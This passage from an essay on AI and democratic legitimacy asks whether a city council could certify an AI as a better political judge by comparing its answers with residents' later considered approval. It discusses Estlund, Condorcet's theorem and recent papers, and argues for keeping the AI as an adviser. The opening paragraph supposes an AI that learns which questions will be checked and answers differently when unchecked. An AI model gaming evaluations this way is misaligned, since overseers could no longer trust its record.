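An AI could also work out which questions the council will mark. Secret spot checks don't help, because the AI would know that nobody can look up whether the charge is fair. A good record on traffic questions shows how the AI answers when it can be checked, and it may answer differently when it can't.

The council could add moral questions that almost everyone now answers the same way, such as whether a city may reserve park benches for one race. An AI that failed these would clearly be unfit. But an AI trained on modern text will usually pass, because that text reflects the agreement, so passing is weak evidence of how it would judge questions that still divide Harbour and Hill.

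### What would make the AI's answer right

Whether delayed endorsement can certify better judgment depends partly on what makes a political answer right in the first place.

On some views, an answer is right because citizens would approve of it after proper reflection. If so, a well-run panel measures rightness, with some sampling error, and an AI that accurately forecasts the panel's verdict is accurate about what is right. The disagreement between Harbour and Hill also becomes less troubling, because M would be right for one district and U for the other, leaving only the question of which district the decision belongs to. The AI could then judge better than citizens do today, but not better than they would after reflection.

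Philosophers who tie rightness to agreement rarely mean majority approval. Estlund discusses contractualism, which holds, roughly, that a law is just if nobody in a certain imaginary situation could reasonably object to it. A single victim of a cruel proposal can veto it in that situation, but not in a real vote. Estlund thinks giving every real voter a veto would be a mistake, because unreasonable people could use it to block any change. So even a contractualist wouldn't call the charge fair just because 58 per cent of a panel approved it. The council would do better to ask the other 42 per cent for their strongest objection and find out whether anyone can answer it.

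If some things are unjust whatever anyone thinks of them, later approval is only a proxy for justice, and it is only as reliable as informed people's judgment. Condorcet's theorem shows how much depends on that reliability. If each member of a panel of 200 independently has a 55 per cent chance of judging a measure correctly, the majority will be right about 91 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 7 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often. Estlund points out that people can easily do worse than a coin toss, for example in a society whose members are systematically racist. But he is too optimistic when he describes a correct majority as almost certain among 1,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time. The chance is about 73 per cent, and it takes about 10,000 people to raise it to 98 per cent.

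If political questions have no right answers, an AI cannot judge them better than citizens do. Estlund thinks few people believe there are no right answers once they notice how little he means by truth. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust, and nobody needs a theory of the nature of moral facts to say so.

No experiment can settle which of these views is right, and reasonable people hold each of them. Certifying the AI on the ground that reflective approval makes an answer right would therefore rest on a premise that many qualified people reject, however well the AI scores.

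### Predicting citizens and replacing them

A good score could still support one claim, that the AI predicts citizens' considered judgments well, and better than citizens predict their own. The council could test this by asking the AI and the residents, before each of a hundred measures, what share of each district would approve after a year and two weekends of deliberation. If the AI's forecasts were closer in both Harbour and Hill, and the AI had not helped form the approval, then people who judge by means and people who judge by use could both accept the result, though it would not show which of them is right.

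Residents deciding about the charge may care that people like them tended to change their minds, and why. Estlund's standard allows them to consider this, because it applies to ruling people. He lets everybody use whatever sources they think best when forming their own opinions about justice, so residents who doubt the AI can ignore it and others can follow it.

The same claim is a poor basis for authority, because even a perfect forecast gets its weight from the citizens' judgment it predicts. If somebody could predict jury verdicts with 95 per cent accuracy, nobody would let him send people to prison without a trial. The verdict binds people because a jury heard the evidence and the defendant had a chance to answer it. Similarly, if the council adopted whatever the AI predicted residents would approve of, no resident would have weighed the reasons, and those who objected would have had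 nobody to persuade.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) takes a similar position on AI systems that help to formulate a public's collective judgment. It treats the results as tools for self-discovery and sense-making, and calls making them binding "profoundly disempowering". Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider the related question of whether experts or the public should decide which values AI systems follow. They think the better argument against leaving it to experts is that some people would illegitimately coerce others, but they add that this depends on whether an AI's values can coerce its users. A forecast that automatically becomes law coerces residents, but it's less obvious that an adviser they can ignore does.

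Some arguments for rule by an AI would still hold despite all this. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise don't apply to an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or together. He objects instead that people ruled this way would have no adequate opportunity to build their own record of moral achievement. That objection would hold even if the AI could be certified as the better judge, but it will persuade only those who value such a record enough to accept some worse decisions for it.

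Estlund recounts an argument from Aristotle that gives a more practical reason to keep the AI as an adviser. Even the wisest person usually decides better with others than alone, so the AI alone should be compared with the AI and the residents together. Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so much wiser that the others would only get in the way, and Estlund notes that the wise could listen to everybody and still keep the votes for themselves. The argument therefore supports consulting residents more strongly than it supports letting them decide.

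Advice can also turn into authority gradually. If things go badly, a councillor will have to explain herself if she overruled a highly rated AI, but not if she followed it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* asks "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" The council could reduce this risk by using the forecasts to decide what residents should discuss, not what to adopt. If a poll shows 40 per cent support for the charge and the AI forecasts that deliberation would raise it to 65, the council has a reason to convene a panel. If support on the panel is still 40 per cent after deliberation, the charge doesn't go ahead, and the AI's forecasting record gets worse.
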